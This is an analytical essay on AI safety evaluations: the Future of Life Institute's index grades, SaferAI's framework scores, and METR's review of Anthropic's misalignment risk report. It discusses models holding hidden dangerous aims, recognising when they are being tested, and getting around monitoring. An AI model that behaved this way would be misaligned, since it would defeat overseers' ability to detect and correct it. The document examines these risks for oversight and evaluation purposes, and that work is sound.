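Seven experts graded nine companies for the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They included computer scientist Stuart Russell, Oxford AI governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who leads the advocacy group Encode. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. Four companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from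 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety |
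|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers used an absolute scale, not a ranking, so all nine companies could have passed or all could have failed. But most of the indicators describe practice, such as whether a company pays people to find weaknesses, protects whistleblowers and lets outsiders test a model before release. A developer can do all of this and still have a model that is too dangerous.

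The existential safety domain comes closer to measuring adequate safety. It grades how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+, and six failed. The panel called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". One objection was that "detection is not prevention", since examining a model's internal workings or reading its written reasoning may reveal a dangerous aim but does not remove it.

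Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade, so good marks elsewhere can outweigh a bad one here. Anthropic earned a B- or better in four of the other five domains. Without existential safety, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B-, and OpenAI's from C to C+. Even this domain partly rewards effort, since two of its four indicators are a company's own safety research and its support for outside safety research.

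The institute also reports ranks, which can mislead. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, but its grade only rose from D to D+, and it gained one of those places because xAI, previously fourth, fell from D to F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, reported that the top performers were widening the gap, but a gap between companies can widen while all of them remain unsafe.

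The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and that it struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. For instance, xAI fell in the index the first time it didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of the fall may reflect its silence. The index also can't cover spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

The choice of indicators affects the grades too. Information sharing counts as much as existential safety, and its indicators include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for considering such a ban a mistake.

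### The peer ceiling

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks against a fixed benchmark. The benchmark has 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it has almost no room for improvement. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

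Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score any of the 12 developers achieved on each criterion and combining these using the same weights. A developer that adopted all of these leading provisions would score 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
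|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

This is the most direct measurement so far of the gap between the two benchmarks, at least for what companies promise. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score 46 points below the standard taken from other dangerous industries. A typical developer falls 82 points short of that standard and could gain 36 of those points by copying its peers.

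The 36 points resemble case 3, where a better method exists but few developers use it. The other 46 shouldn't all be treated as case 2, because percentage points don't measure risk and a provision that no company has adopted may still be feasible. For example, no framework scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk not yet identified. Anthropic described open-ended testing of its models as early as 2022, so a developer could promise such a search now. For criteria like this one, the peer ceiling reflects only what developers have promised, which is less than they could do.

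The two explanations are hardest to separate for risk analysis, which has the lowest ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. But risk analysis also includes stating how much risk the company will accept, and every developer scored below 25% on that. Stating a limit does not require new science, although showing that a model meets it does. Peer practice is therefore weakest on stating acceptable risk, which is the first step of an adequate-safety duty.

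The scores are also based on what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. A company with good unpublished practices would score worse than it deserves. The scores do not measure quality either, so a developer that sets a capability threshold far too high can get the same credit as one that sets it sensibly. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

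A framework's rating depends heavily on what the assessor puts at the top of the scale. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain of its index, but left the grading to its panel. The panel gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, which sound far better than SaferAI's scores of 34% and 33%. It also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI had Meta ahead by a point. Part of the difference may come from revisions to the frameworks. SaferAI's study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

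The index's reviewers want Anthropic to restore that promise and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Amodei answered similar criticism in October, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively. These examples are evidence of conduct, so they are a fair answer to anyone who grades only documents, but they don't address the reviewers' request for a limit.

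### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR assesses whether the risk itself is low. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. The review does not compare Anthropic with its competitors.

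Their best guess was that it was, though mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high before you read a report. If the risk is low, the developer's methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time. If they also do so 60% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring report should lower your estimate only to about 14%. If they did so just 5% of the time when the risk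 is high, it should lower your estimate to about 1%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe anyway, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" if a model did have such severe hidden misalignment. Any one of these layers could keep the risk low if it were strong enough, but METR relied mostly on the first.

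### Why the conclusion expires

A simple model shows what happens when the first layer goes. Let a be the chance that a model has dangerous aims, c the chance that such a model is capable of acting on them successfully in a given year if nobody interferes, and s the chance that the safeguards then fail. The yearly risk is

R = a × c × s.

Suppose the evidence can only show that a is at most 1 in 10 and s at most 1 in 2. These are weak assurances, but if c is 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most 1 in 20,000, half the limit used in the three cases. If the next model is far more capable and c rises to 1 in 10, the risk could be as high as 1 in 200, fifty times the limit. The safeguards and the training are no worse than before, but the model's incompetence now reduces the risk much less.

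In practice, a and s would probably also get worse, or at least become harder to bound. METR (2026) had already objected in March that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 might miss misalignment because the model could tell when it was being tested. A more capable model is likely to be better at recognizing tests and getting around monitoring.

Capabilities are also growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, and it would have more than doubled between mid-July, when the models in Anthropic's report date from, and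 METR's update on 20 November. These are mostly software tasks, not attempts at sabotage, so the figure can't be used as c in the formula. But the skills overlap, and the paper adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to show that a model is still too weak to be dangerous.

Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly with scale. In August it rated the risk from misalignment "low", which is already less reassuring than the rating in its first such report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises that earlier report as putting the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". The two reports don't cover exactly the same risk, and a regulator can't tell from either rating how close the risk is to an acceptable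 limit.

### How much outsiders can see

METR described its October review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation into how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time looking at risk from automated research. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't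 discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which, METR says, had several plausible interpretations.

This level of access does not have to come with secrecy. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

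Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and the team will publish its findings. The security reason is hard to dispute for information such as the details of a filter against biological weapons. The commercial reason is more awkward, because facts about how quickly a company is automating its research are commercially valuable for the same reason they matter to the public.

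Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so an evaluator's verdict is largely a judgement call. If the evidence is public, outside scientists can form their own view, competitors can copy methods that work, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will prevent complete openness.

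Critics also question METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

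METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which counts against the suspicion that friendship has softened its conclusions, although nobody can tell how a more distant reviewer would have read the same evidence. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because Anthropic would be free to carry on even if METR found that the risk had become unacceptable. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but even those auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework.

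A law that put the burden of proof on developers could give METR's verdict more force. Anthropic would then have to respond to the finding that its report can't confidently rule out misalignment, perhaps by showing in another way that its models were still too weak to do serious harm.
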